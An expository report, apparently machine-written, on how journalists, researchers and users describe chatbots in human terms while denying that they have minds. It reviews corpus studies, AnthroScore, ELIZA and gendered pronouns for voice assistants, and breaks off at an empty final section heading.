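# Inconsistent anthropomorphism in public writing about chatbots and its effects on trust

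## What counts as inconsistent writing about a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that people converse with in ordinary language, usually by typing. The best-known current ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that produce text. Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text, adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model predicts the next piece of a text well. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. When a user types a message, the model produces its reply piece by piece.

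Journalists, officials and ordinary users say that a chatbot is only a program, but they also write that it "knows", "admitted" or "wanted" something. Inconsistent anthropomorphism is the combination of the two. Anthropomorphism alone means attributing human traits, such as thought, feeling or intention, to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats it as something observers do when they take a system to have understanding or concern, whether or not it has any. Human-like wording is language that normally describes people and that a writer applies to an AI system, whatever the writer believes about the system. It is easier to study than anthropomorphism because it is visible in the text. It is hard to tell whether writers have contradicted themselves, mostly because their wording may not reflect what they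 believe.

How chatbots themselves speak is a separate subject from how people write about them. Companies give their products names and voices and have them say "I", which Freire and colleagues call anthropomorphic design. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) examines a ChatGPT conversation that went badly wrong and concludes that the plain meaning of the replies encouraged users to misunderstand how the program works. That criticism is of the product, which would still apologize in the first person if newspapers stopped using human verbs to describe it.

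### Dismissals and the three grades of human-like wording

A mechanistic dismissal is a statement that a chatbot is only a program and therefore does not think, understand or feel. A typical example is "ChatGPT is just software, so it doesn't understand a word you type."

Human-like wording comes in three grades, each of which commits the writer to a different claim. Agentic wording presents the system as the doer of an action, as in "ChatGPT wrote the essay". Mental wording attributes thought or knowledge to it, as in "ChatGPT knows that the essay is due on Friday". Experience wording attributes feelings or sensations to it, as in "ChatGPT was hurt by the teacher's comments". Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, which includes planning and communication, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. Freire and colleagues point out that crediting a system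 with competence does not imply that it feels anything.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) classify sentences by two tests: whether the verb belongs mainly to people, and whether the sentence makes the AI system the doer or a tool that someone uses. "AI is crafting content" is human-like on both counts. "AI is producing content" has a more neutral verb but keeps the AI as the doer, so they still count it as anthropomorphic. Only a sentence in which people use AI to produce content has neither feature. This definition is broad. By the second test alone, "the printer jammed" would qualify, so wording that makes AI the doer is weak evidence of what a writer thinks.

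Some verbs are hard to classify. The sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" grammatically presents ChatGPT as a speaker. Freire and colleagues suggest that readers may then infer an intention to speak, though they doubt that grammar alone causes anthropomorphism. "Says" is best treated as agentic. "Wanted" is mental wording if it refers to a goal, but closer to experience wording if it refers to a craving.

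An invented news item shows how easily the forms mix. The left column, read downwards, makes one paragraph.

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| Millbrook council withdrew its new chatbot on Tuesday after complaints about wrong recycling dates. | Neither; the council is the doer |
| The chatbot runs on a large language model, which generates replies from statistical patterns in text. | Mechanical description |
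| It is only a program, so it does not think or feel. | Mechanistic dismissal |
| Last week it sent 40 households the wrong date. | Agentic wording |
| It knew about the bank holiday but thought the holiday fell on a Friday. | Mental wording |
| When one resident swore at it, the chatbot was hurt. | Experience wording |
| "It lied to me and it ought to be ashamed," she said. | Blame, in a resident's voice |

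The reporter denies that the chatbot thinks or feels, then reports what it thought and that it was hurt. She contradicts herself if she means the words literally. "Sent 40 households the wrong date" is consistent with her denials, since a program that doesn't think can still send out a wrong date. Quoting the resident does not commit the reporter to the resident's remark. If a council spokesman had made the denials and the reporter had written the rest, the paragraph would read just as oddly, but no one person would have said both things. Anyone who counts inconsistent articles therefore needs a rule for how to treat quotations.

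### Four kinds of inconsistency

The Millbrook item is inconsistent within one text, which is the easiest kind to find, because a reader needs only the article.

A publication can also be inconsistent by breaking its own rule. A newsroom may follow guidance such as the Associated Press Stylebook, or have a house rule against human terms for AI, and still print "the chatbot knew". This is inconsistent even if the article never denies that chatbots know things. Usually an editor wrote the rule and a reporter wrote the article on deadline.

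A person is also inconsistent if they say that chatbots in general have no minds but describe last night's exchange by saying "at first it was confused, but then it understood me". Experts do this too. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes David Silver, the lead researcher on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, who said of one match that only towards the end "AlphaGo thought it would win". Mitchell accepts that scientists at DeepMind, the company behind the program, know it has no thoughts in the way humans do. To establish this kind of inconsistency, an investigator has to collect the general opinion and the particular description from the same person, and a newspaper archive seldom holds both.

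In the last kind of inconsistency, someone denies that a chatbot has a mind but blames or insults it as if it were a person. The evidence for this is hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself by responsibility for various harms. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives wrong information about allergies and a customer has a life-threatening reaction. A participant who ranks the AI system first does not necessarily think it has a mind, because people also hold faulty brakes responsible for a crash and mean only that the brakes caused it. Swearing at a chatbot may likewise express only frustration, as swearing at a stuck drawer does. People contradict their denial when their blame makes sense only for someone who could have known better, as with "it lied" and "it ought to be ashamed".

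### Descriptions that dismiss nothing and verbs that claim nothing

"Generates replies from statistical patterns in text" describes how a chatbot works but leaves open whether something that works that way can think. Similarly, a neurologist who describes cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals has not denied that the patient has opinions. To conclude from the mechanism that a chatbot can't think or feel, a writer needs the further premise that nothing with this mechanism could. Adding the word "only" to the description tends to introduce that premise without an argument. A sceptical tone doesn't turn a description into a dismissal either. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) classes LLMs among "synthetic media generating machines". The phrase is deflating, and her article is critical of the whole idea of AI, but the phrase itself only describes what the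 machines make.

Mental verbs can also be used without implying a mind. Nobody who says "the car needs gas" thinks the car has desires. Yet News From The States reported that the researcher Jo Mackiewicz and her colleagues included "needs" in the list of mental verbs they searched for in a large collection of news text. A raw count of such verbs would therefore include many sentences that don't attribute a mind to anything. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage remarked that he found mental terms convenient for describing the calculating machinery he was designing, although he meant only mechanical action.

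One rough check is to paraphrase the sentence in mechanical terms. Hou and colleagues did this systematically to prepare texts for their experiment, changing "the model thinks about the problem" to "the model processes the problem", and "answers" to "outputs an answer". If the paraphrase keeps the sentence's point, the mental verb was probably shorthand. For example, "the chatbot knows the bin schedule" can become "the schedule is in the chatbot's data" with little loss of meaning. But changing "the chatbot admitted that it had lied" to "the chatbot produced a sentence saying that it had lied" removes the suggestion that the system looked back on what it had done and owned up, which is what made the claim newsworthy. Readers would not accept any mechanical paraphrase of "was hurt" as the same claim.

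Even a real contradiction does not show which statement is wrong. A reporter who writes both "it does not think" and "it thought" has, read literally, written at least one false sentence, and the false one could be the denial. Freire and colleagues are wary of anthropomorphism, but they say explicitly that not every psychological attribution to an artificial system has to be mistaken, and that each capacity needs its own evidence.

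### ELIZA and wishful mnemonics

The classic case of a person who knew better comes from the 1960s. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that Weizenbaum had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to carry on typed conversations. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. The program scanned a sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence according to a template attached to that keyword, and reassembled the parts. Given "It seems that you hate me", it dropped "It seems that", swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would have processed any other verb in place of "hate" the same way. When it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or reworked something the user had typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

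The psychotherapist's role hid how little ELIZA understood. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the doctor has a purpose, not that the doctor has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users read understanding into its replies in the same way, and Weizenbaum reported that some were very hard to convince that it was not human. According to Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Weizenbaum had set out to build a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret such conversations, not a chatbot.

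Weizenbaum expected that people would stop seeing a program as intelligent once its workings were explained. It then "stands revealed as a mere collection of procedures", he wrote, and the observer comes to regard it as a curio. His own secretary became the famous counterexample. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes his later accounts, in which she had watched him work on the program for months and of course knew that it was a machine, yet asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences. *A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript in the Computer History Museum's archive, contains the story of a company vice-president who mistook a version of the program for a colleague, Daniel Bobrow. The vice-president acted consistently with a false belief, whereas the secretary, by Weizenbaum's account, acted as though she didn't know what she knew about the program.

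The anecdote is weaker evidence than people have taken it to be. It rests on Weizenbaum's word, and the secretary may have asked for privacy simply because she was typing personal things and didn't want her employer to read them, just as she might not want him to read her diary. Berry and Ciston add that later writers often conflate her with the "young lady" in the dialogue Weizenbaum published, which exists in several versions and was tidied before it was printed.

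What Weizenbaum observed later became known as the ELIZA effect. Douglas Hofstadter defined it in 1995, in a passage Berry and Ciston quote, as people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted" into symbols that computers string together. The definition fits both the vice-president and the secretary, since it does not require the user to mistake the machine for a human.

In 1976, ten years after the ELIZA paper, the computer scientist Drew McDermott made the same complaint about his own profession. In a passage that Mitchell reproduces, he wrote that researchers were naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" after the mental abilities they hoped the parts would have, and he called such names wishful mnemonics. A researcher who labels his main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he was supposed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".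 McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in IBM's claim that its Watson system "understands context and nuance in seven languages", and in tests with names like "Reading Comprehension". She argues that even when experts use such terms as shorthand, the terms can mislead the public and shape the experts' own thinking. Her examples illustrate the wording but don't measure its effects on anyone.

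### Trust, reliance and delegation

Weizenbaum also had a practical worry. People were making important decisions in response to computer output, and its readers had to judge whether to believe it. If such a simple program could maintain an illusion of understanding, it might also create an illusion of sound judgment. However, believing a machine is different from acting on its output, so researchers need separate words for them.

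Trust is a person's attitude that a system can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, such as following its advice. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows the system where it is right and overrules it where it is wrong. Delegation goes further than reliance because the person hands the task or decision to the system instead of handling it themselves with the system's advice.

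Suppose Millbrook council brings its chatbot back for office use, and two clerks each ask it for the same ten recycling dates. Each gets nine correct answers and one wrong one. Ana gives the chatbot 2 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire, but she is in a hurry and copies all ten dates. Ben gives it 6 out of 7, but he still checks the dates against the calendar and corrects the wrong one. Ana trusts the chatbot less than Ben does but relies on it more. Ben's reliance is appropriate in all ten cases, while Ana's is appropriate only in the nine where the chatbot was right. The council then proposes delegation, letting the chatbot send dates straight to households without a clerk reading them first. Ana supports the proposal because she dislikes the job, and Ben opposes it because he remembers that the chatbot got a date wrong.

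## How often do news reports give chatbots minds, and how often do they deny them?

Researchers measure how common human-like wording is by counting features of language in large collections of texts, a method called a corpus study. Their figures for news range from under 1% to 88%, mostly because they count different things. Allowing for that, their results are fairly consistent. Reporters often write that a chatbot does something, seldom that it thinks or knows, and almost never that it feels. Explicit denials that chatbots have minds seem to be about as rare as wording that implies they do. None of the researchers counted the articles that contain both.

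The invented item about Millbrook council shows how results depend on what researchers count. Three of its seven sentences contain human-like wording in the reporter's own voice: one agentic, one mental and one experience. A researcher who counts all three would report 43% of sentences, while one who counts only mental wording would report 14%. A researcher who counts articles with at least one human-like sentence would report 100%. If the newspaper also ran nine articles about AI that month with no human-like wording, that last figure would drop to 10%.

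### How AnthroScore works

The best-known automatic measure of anthropomorphism is AnthroScore (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024), which relies on the fact that English writers use "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things. If a sentence describes a system the way people usually describe a person, "he" or "she" should fit well in place of the system's name.

The program first finds each sentence that mentions the system and hides the name, so that "ChatGPT decided to apologize" becomes "____ decided to apologize". It then passes the sentence to RoBERTa, a small language model that developers trained to guess missing words from the words on either side. RoBERTa assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The program adds up the probabilities of the human pronouns, does the same for the non-human ones, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

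A = ln (P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns))

Suppose the human pronouns get a total probability of 0.6 and the non-human ones 0.2, with the rest going to other words. The ratio is 3, and Cheng and colleagues take its natural logarithm, so the score is about 1.1. A score of 1 means that human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely as non-human ones, and a score of 0 means that the two are equally likely. If the two probabilities were swapped, the sentence would score about −1.1.

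The score for an article, or for a whole newspaper, is the average over its sentences, so ordinary sentences can offset a vividly human one. For example, a sentence scoring 1.1 and another scoring −3.3 average −1.1. Low scores are also normal. In a random sample of the sentences that Cheng and colleagues scored, the average was −3.28, which means non-human pronouns were about 27 times as likely as human ones.

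To check the measure, two of the researchers read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked the ones that attributed feelings, thoughts or human-like behavior to a system. Those sentences were significantly more likely than the others to have above-average scores.

AnthroScore does not separate claims that chatbots have minds from denials, which is a serious flaw for studying inconsistency. One of the high-scoring examples that Cheng and colleagues print begins "Large language models don't actually think" and goes on to mention elementary mistakes. With the name hidden, the sentence is about thinking and making mistakes, which people mostly write about other people, and the "don't" evidently did not lower the score much. A newspaper that denied in every article that chatbots think could still score high for anthropomorphism.

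Hou and colleagues avoided this when they set up an LLM to detect human-like wording. They instructed it not to flag negated claims, such as "AI does not understand language", which also means that it does not count denials. They also told it to mark human-like wording inside quotations as quoted, which would separate the Millbrook resident's "it lied to me" from the reporter's own words.

### Headlines and research abstracts

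Cheng and colleagues used AnthroScore to compare the abstracts of about 602,000 computer science and statistics papers, posted between 2007 and September 2023, with the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news items that cited those papers. They scored sentences that referred to a technical product by a general term such as "algorithm", "system" or "model".

The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, both overall and in each of the ten largest fields. The difference remained when the researchers looked only at the papers that the news items cited, which suggests that it didn't arise just because journalists picked papers whose abstracts already scored higher. The verbs most typical of high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool", most of which imply an agent.

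This comparison is now mainly of historical interest because nearly all of the period it covers came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The headlines also yielded only about 3,000 usable mentions, against some 950,000 in the abstracts. Headlines have to attract readers, so their language is probably more anthropomorphic than that of the articles beneath them.

The scientists' wording became more anthropomorphic over those years, while the headlines showed no statistically significant rise. The trend among scientists has continued. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above 0. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024 among computer science papers that mentioned a system, network or model. Among papers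 about LLMs, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied AnthroScore to public discussion of LLMs in health care, including 2,254 news items from December 2022 to December 2024. The news items mostly scored below 0, which means that in a typical item "it" fitted better than "he" or "she" in place of the LLM's name. Scores for TikTok videos and Reddit posts varied more.

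### The 88% figure

Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, had people read the texts. The news half of their collection contained only 49 articles, published in May and June 2023 by BBC News, the *New York Times* and the technology site *The Register*, all with a term such as "AI" or "ChatGPT" in the title. The other half contained the abstracts of the long papers at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language technology.

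Two of three trained students read each text, and an academic reviewed their labels. The students picked out the sentences that made a claim and sorted the claims into three classes. "We trained the model on the dataset" is not anthropomorphic. "The model learnt the class labels" is ambiguous, because a specialist reads "learnt" as a technical term and a newcomer may not. "The model knows" is explicitly anthropomorphic, as are "understands", "writes" and "says", so the explicit class includes much of what this report calls agentic wording.

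| | News articles | ACL abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 49 | 603 |
| Claims | 756 | 3,584 |
| Claims with any human-like wording | 24.5% | 22.7% |
| Claims with explicit human-like wording | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| Texts with any human-like wording | 88% | 64% |
| Texts with explicit human-like wording | 47% | 13% |

The paper's summary gives the share of ACL abstracts with some human-like wording as 74%, but its detailed counts show 386 of 603, or 64%. The news figure is right, with at least one human-like claim in 43 of the 49 articles.

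The journalists used human-like wording in 24.5% of their claims, only slightly more than the scientists' 22.7%. More news articles than abstracts contained such wording (88% against 64%), largely because the articles were longer, averaging about 15 claims to the abstracts' 6. If human-like wording were spread randomly across claims at those rates, it would appear in more than 98% of 15-claim articles and about 79% of 6-claim abstracts. The real shares are lower because claims with such wording tend to cluster in the same texts. The journalists did use explicitly human-like wording more often, in 7.3% of their claims, which is two and a half times the scientists' rate.

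The exact percentages are not very reliable. The 49 articles are not a random sample of AI news, and even if they were, the true share with explicit wording could be anywhere from about 34% to 61%. The researchers also chose not to calculate how often their annotators agreed, because they considered the judgment subjective.

Shardlow and colleagues' hand labels are a harder test of AnthroScore than the one its inventors gave it. Across a set of ACL abstracts, the correlation between the scores and the labels was only 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Ibrahim and Cheng found that 11% of the abstracts in the ACL's archive were anthropomorphic by 2022, while Shardlow and colleagues found 64% at that year's main conference. The archive includes other, less anthropomorphic venues, but that can hardly explain a sixfold gap. An annotator needs only one phrase like "the model learnt"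 to label an abstract anthropomorphic, whereas AnthroScore puts a sentence above 0 only when "he" or "she" is more likely than "it".

*When Algorithms ‘Think’*, a thesis from Utrecht University, reports a similar result for news. A program that parsed grammar found active wording that presents AI as an agent, while AnthroScore found subtler, more metaphorical cases. It is probably best to treat the two as measures of different things.

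### Searching for mental verbs

A simpler method is to search for mental verbs directly. Aune, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2025, *Technical Communication Quarterly*) did this in a news corpus of 20 billion words. They found "AI needs" 661 times and "ChatGPT knows" 32 times, but many of these uses were not anthropomorphic. "AI needs to be regulated", for example, is about what governments should do.

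The phrase "AI needs" appears 661 times in 20 billion words, or about once every 30 million, but nearly all of those words are about subjects other than AI. It would be better to divide by the number of sentences in which AI or ChatGPT does anything, but a raw count doesn't include that number. Searching for exact word pairs also misses phrases such as "the chatbot knew" and "it apparently thinks".

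### The 8.8% figure

Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) provide the most informative count for this question, in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, because they separated agentic, mental and experience wording and also looked for denials. They started with 18,032 English-language articles about AI, published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in several parts of the world. A text-matching program picked out 1,631 articles mainly about LLMs. Accounts of the study give this share as 9.2%, but 1,631 of 18,032 is 9.0%.

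A parser then found 2,188 sentences in which an LLM was the grammatical subject. Human coders judged whether each sentence presented the LLM as an agent, and used a dictionary of words for mental capacities to judge whether the sentence attributed a mind to the LLM. The coders agreed reasonably well, with scores of 0.76 and 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Articles | Share of LLM articles | Share of all AI articles |
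|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly about LLMs | 1,631 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Agentic wording | 742 | 45.5% | 4.1% |
| Mental wording | 144 | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Experience wording | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In these outlets, nearly half the articles about LLMs described the system as performing actions, about one in eleven attributed thoughts or knowledge to it, and none attributed feelings to it. This is roughly what one would expect if most reporters treat verbs like "writes" as ordinary description and are warier of "knows". Guidance such as the Associated Press's may have encouraged that caution, though nobody has tested whether it did.

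The 2,188 sentences average only 1.3 per article. ChatGPT is surely the subject of more sentences than that in an article about it, so the parser probably missed many that used "it" or "the chatbot". In the Millbrook item, the only sentence with mental wording is "It knew about the bank holiday", and its subject is a pronoun. The true shares for agentic and mental wording are therefore likely to be somewhat higher than the table shows.

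Mental wording did not vary significantly by region, but it did vary by outlet. The *New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP used it disproportionately often. Some articles used it when repeating a company's claims, and others used it as conventional shorthand. Nguyen and Wischnewski also found critics using it to attack chatbots, for instance by calling them "bullshitters". A bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true, so the insult, read literally, implies that the chatbot has an attitude to truth. Hostile articles can therefore add to the count of mental wording, just as enthusiastic ones do.

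### How both figures can be right

The 88% and 8.8% figures are both shares of articles that contain at least one instance of something, but they aren't directly comparable. The researchers studied different articles, searched different sentences and looked for different things.

| | The 88% figure | The 8.8% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 49 articles with an AI term in the title | 1,631 articles mainly about LLMs |
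| Outlets and dates | 3 outlets, May and June 2023 | 15 outlets, 2022 to 2024 |
| Unit searched | Every claim, about any AI system | Sentences with an LLM as grammatical subject |
| Definition | Anything from "the model learnt" to "the model knows" | Wording for thought or knowledge |

The definition probably matters most. In Shardlow and colleagues' 49 articles, the figure is 88% when any human-like wording counts and 47% when only explicit wording does. The lower figure is close to the 45.5% that Nguyen and Wischnewski report for agentic wording, which makes sense because both categories include "writes" and "says", though the closeness may be partly luck because the first sample is so small. Counting only mental wording excludes those verbs and lowers the figure further, to 8.8% in Nguyen and Wischnewski's larger sample.

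The difference in the unit of analysis shifts the results in the same direction. Shardlow and colleagues' annotators considered every claim in an article, about 15 on average, so they had more chances to find anthropomorphism than Nguyen and Wischnewski's coders, who had one or two sentences per article.

The same 144 articles are 8.8% of those about LLMs but only 0.8% of those about AI. The lower figure is accurate, but most of the other AI articles covered topics such as chip companies or regulation, where reporters had little reason to say what a chatbot knows. The 8.8% figure is therefore the better measure of how reporters describe chatbots. The claim that human-like wording saturates the news depends on the 88% figure, which counts "machine learning" as human-like wording.

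### Before and after ChatGPT

Limited evidence suggests that anthropomorphic wording in the news became much more common in total after fluent chatbots arrived, but not as a share of AI coverage.

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They used an automatic parser to label each participant's role in a sentence. In "AI thinks she will go grey early", for example, "AI" is the thinker. They then counted the sentences in which AI filled a thinking or communicating role.

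Before the launch, 190 sentences qualified, or 3.22% of those that mentioned AI. Afterwards, 1,011 did, or 2.33%. The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. The researchers point out that someone who read only AI news became less likely to meet this wording in a given sentence, while someone who read the news at random became far more likely to meet it.

Much of the fall in the share comes from one cliché. In 2022 image generators were new, and websites ran many items like "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50". Two coders put 42 and 48 of the 190 earlier sentences in this group, but only 11 and 17 of a sample of 200 later ones. Without the cliché, the share falls from roughly 2.5% to 2.2%, so the cliché accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. The remaining drop is too small to show that reporters became more careful.

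Both coders found that descriptions of AI communicating, such as "AI said" or "we asked AI", grew more than any other kind of wording. This finding is rough, since the coders gave the same label to only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. One coder, a computer scientist, tended to see established technical terms, while the other, a social scientist, tended to see stronger anthropomorphism. The count also covered only the term "AI", so it excluded "ChatGPT said", which was presumably one of the phrases that spread fastest.

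In Singapore, Tandoc, Seet and colleagues hand-coded 336 articles about chatbots, virtual assistants, social robots and similar systems for *Exploring AI identity* (2025). The articles appeared on three news sites between 2001 and September 2023. Most presented the technology as a tool. About 62% cast it as an assistant and 53% as a source of information, while 10% cast it as a companion and 5% as a friend.

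After ChatGPT's release, the coverage became, if anything, less anthropomorphic. The share of articles that described the AI as a companion fell from 12.6% in those up to 2022 to 4.8% in those from 2023, and the share that described it as acting autonomously fell from 12.1% to 2.9%. The later group has only 105 articles, so 2.9% is three articles. The share that presented the AI as having or displaying emotions did not change significantly. Reporters in 2023 also wrote more about risks, regulation and rivalry between companies, and a reporter writing about copyright has less reason to describe the AI as a companion.

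Two of these results seem to conflict with Nguyen and Wischnewski's. They found that the *Straits Times* used mental wording unusually often, yet it supplied most of the articles in the Singapore study, which found little anthropomorphism. But a newspaper can exceed an average of 8.8% and still use little mental wording. They also found no experience wording, whereas 6.5% of the Singapore articles presented the AI as having or displaying emotions. Tandoc and colleagues counted an AI expressing sympathy for a user as displaying emotion, and a reporter can describe a chatbot that says it is sorry without claiming that it feels sorry. Such articles are partly about how chatbots speak, so they are weak evidence about how reporters describe them.

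### How common are denials?

In the only direct count, Nguyen and Wischnewski found that 6.19% of the sentences with an LLM as subject (about 135 of 2,188) contained a negation denying that the system was an agent. Even if each came from a different article, these sentences would appear in only about 8% of the 1,631 articles on LLMs.

This is good evidence that reporters don't routinely attach a disclaimer to a chatbot story, but the figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of how common mechanistic dismissals are. Sentences like "ChatGPT does not act on its own" would make it too high, because they deny agency but leave open whether ChatGPT understands anything. The count also leaves out dismissals in which the LLM is not the subject, such as "there is no mind behind the words", and probably misses many that begin with "it", including the Millbrook reporter's "It is only a program,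 so it does not think or feel." My guess is that the count misses more dismissals than it wrongly includes, because people seem to make this point in many different ways, but no one has checked.

Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that outright dismissals are rare in news about health care. They had an LLM judge whether each text on health care explained how LLMs differ from older information technology, for example by mentioning that they work with probabilities or have no real understanding of what they produce. The LLM's judgments agreed fairly well with those of human coders on a test sample. Such explanations were rare in every channel studied, including news. This category includes dismissals but is broader, since an article that said only that LLMs predict likely words would also qualify.

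Mental wording and denials of a mind appeared at similar rates in the one sample with figures for both. Mental wording appeared in 144 articles, and denials in at most about 135. At least 83% of the articles on LLMs had neither, as far as the method could detect. These articles typically reported that a chatbot had written or produced something, or discussed the company that made it.

The number of articles with both denials and mental wording is unknown, and could be anywhere from zero to about 135. If the two occurred independently, about 12 of the 1,631 articles would contain both. I expect the real number to be higher, because a reporter who discusses whether ChatGPT thinks has reason to use both kinds of sentence. Some of those articles would still be consistent, such as one where an executive says that the model understands and the reporter replies that it does not. To find the real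 contradictions, someone would have to group the coded sentences by article and keep only those in the reporter's own voice.

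## When do writers and users call a chatbot "he" or "she"?

Calling a chatbot "she" is human-like wording, but it doesn't state that the chatbot thinks, knows or feels anything. Sailors also call ships "she" without attributing thoughts to them. Because the pronoun is not agentic, mental or experience wording, it is easy to count, but it is hard to tell what a writer means by it.

The best pronoun counts are for voice assistants such as Alexa, which most users called "she". No comparable count seems to exist for ChatGPT and its rivals. Researchers have instead mostly asked people what gender they perceive in these chatbots, and in the best survey the most common answer was no gender, followed by male.

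### Voice assistants

For *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021), Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues gathered 39,123 English-language reviews and forum posts about Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant. They then ran a co-reference resolver, a program that identifies what each pronoun refers to. In "My sister loves Alexa because she tells jokes", for example, "she" could be Alexa or the sister. The table shows the share of each pronoun that people used for the assistants.

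| Assistant and source | "she" | "he" | singular "they" | "it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, Amazon reviews | 70% | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| Alexa, Google Play reviews | 77% | 0% | 3% | 20% |
| Alexa, Reddit | 75% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Siri, Reddit | 81% | 6% | 3% | 11% |
| Google Assistant, Google Play reviews | 37% | 6% | 3% | 55% |
| Google Assistant, Reddit | 11% | 4% | 5% | 80% |

Abercrombie and colleagues write that users gendered Google Assistant just under half of the time. That fits the 43% figure for Google Play reviews, but the figure for Reddit was only 15%.

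The percentages are less reliable than the size of the collection suggests. The exact Reddit figures for Siri and Google Assistant are consistent with counts of only about 200 and 170 cases. Alexa and Siri are also women's names, so a pronoun resolver trained on ordinary English may link "she" to them too readily.

In 2017, Purington and colleagues coded a smaller set of Alexa reviews by hand and, according to Abercrombie and colleagues, found a roughly even split between personal and object pronouns. The difference could come from the hand coding or the earlier date. Purington and colleagues also found that reviewers who personified the device more were more satisfied with it. This is a correlation, and people may start to call a device "her" because they already like it.

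Of the three products, Siri had the highest share of "she" but the coolest tone in Reddit posts. Abercrombie and colleagues scored the posts with a program that counts emotional words, and Siri scored 42, against 55 for Google Assistant and 60 for Alexa. Some people probably said "she" out of habit, as they would for a ship. Others meant more by it, like the Amazon reviewer who defended calling Alexa "her" by saying "she is more than just a device".

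### Names and voices

An assistant's name seems to affect which pronoun people use for it. Alexa and Google Assistant both spoke in a female voice by default, yet on Google Play "she" made up 77% of the pronouns for Alexa and 37% of those for Google Assistant, whose name is a job description. Other differences between the products may have contributed, but human-like conversation can't explain the gap, because Google Assistant sounded the most human and was also called "it" more often than Alexa or Siri. The researchers asked each assistant 100 questions such as "Do you have kids?" and judged 47% of Google Assistant's replies to be human-like, against 22% of Alexa's and 12% of Siri's.

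Voice strongly affects perceived gender. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), 40 participants rated assistants on a scale from feminine to masculine, and the voice's intended gender explained most of the variation in the ratings. An ambiguous voice may not stop people from gendering an assistant, because they tend to hear such voices as male or female anyway.

Designers of typed chatbots used to choose a gender for them. In a 2020 analysis cited by Abercrombie and colleagues, Feine and colleagues found that more than 75% of the text chatbots they examined presented as female through their names, pictures and descriptions. ChatGPT has no human first name, and a user who types to it hears no voice, so its users have fewer cues for choosing "he" or "she".

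### ChatGPT and the male default

*ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five studies with 1,552 participants in total. Participants were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than female, whether they used rating scales or made up a name for it. This could reverse when the researchers highlighted abilities stereotypically associated with women, such as emotional support. People therefore seem to associate gender with a chatbot's job as well as with the product itself, which may partly explain why household assistants were called "she".

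Asking people about a chatbot's gender can lead them to form an opinion they did not have before. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, reduced this problem by offering "ungendered" and "unsure" as answers in their December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults. Among regular users, 46.6% saw the chatbots they used as ungendered, 25.1% as more male than female and 15.7% as more female than male.

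People also lean slightly towards "masculine" when they judge a chatbot by its conversation. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 Americans each had five three-minute typed chats with an LLM they knew was an AI. The researchers told the model how masculine or feminine to be, and participants rated it from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). Models told to be neutral averaged 2.73, about a quarter of the way from the midpoint of 3 to "slightly masculine". Because these models were following instructions to be neutral, the figure doesn't measure how people perceive an ordinary chatbot.

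The participants' reasons show that a small cue can be enough for someone to assign a chatbot a gender. One participant rated a chatbot slightly masculine because it talked about mixed martial arts, which brought to mind "my husband or brother", although the chatbot had instructions to be very feminine. Another participant treated football as a masculine sign, then remembered that she had watched a game the day before.

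However, these studies measure perceived gender, not pronoun use. Someone who ticks "more male than female" on a questionnaire may still call the chatbot "it" in every message.

### Pronouns on Twitter and in the news

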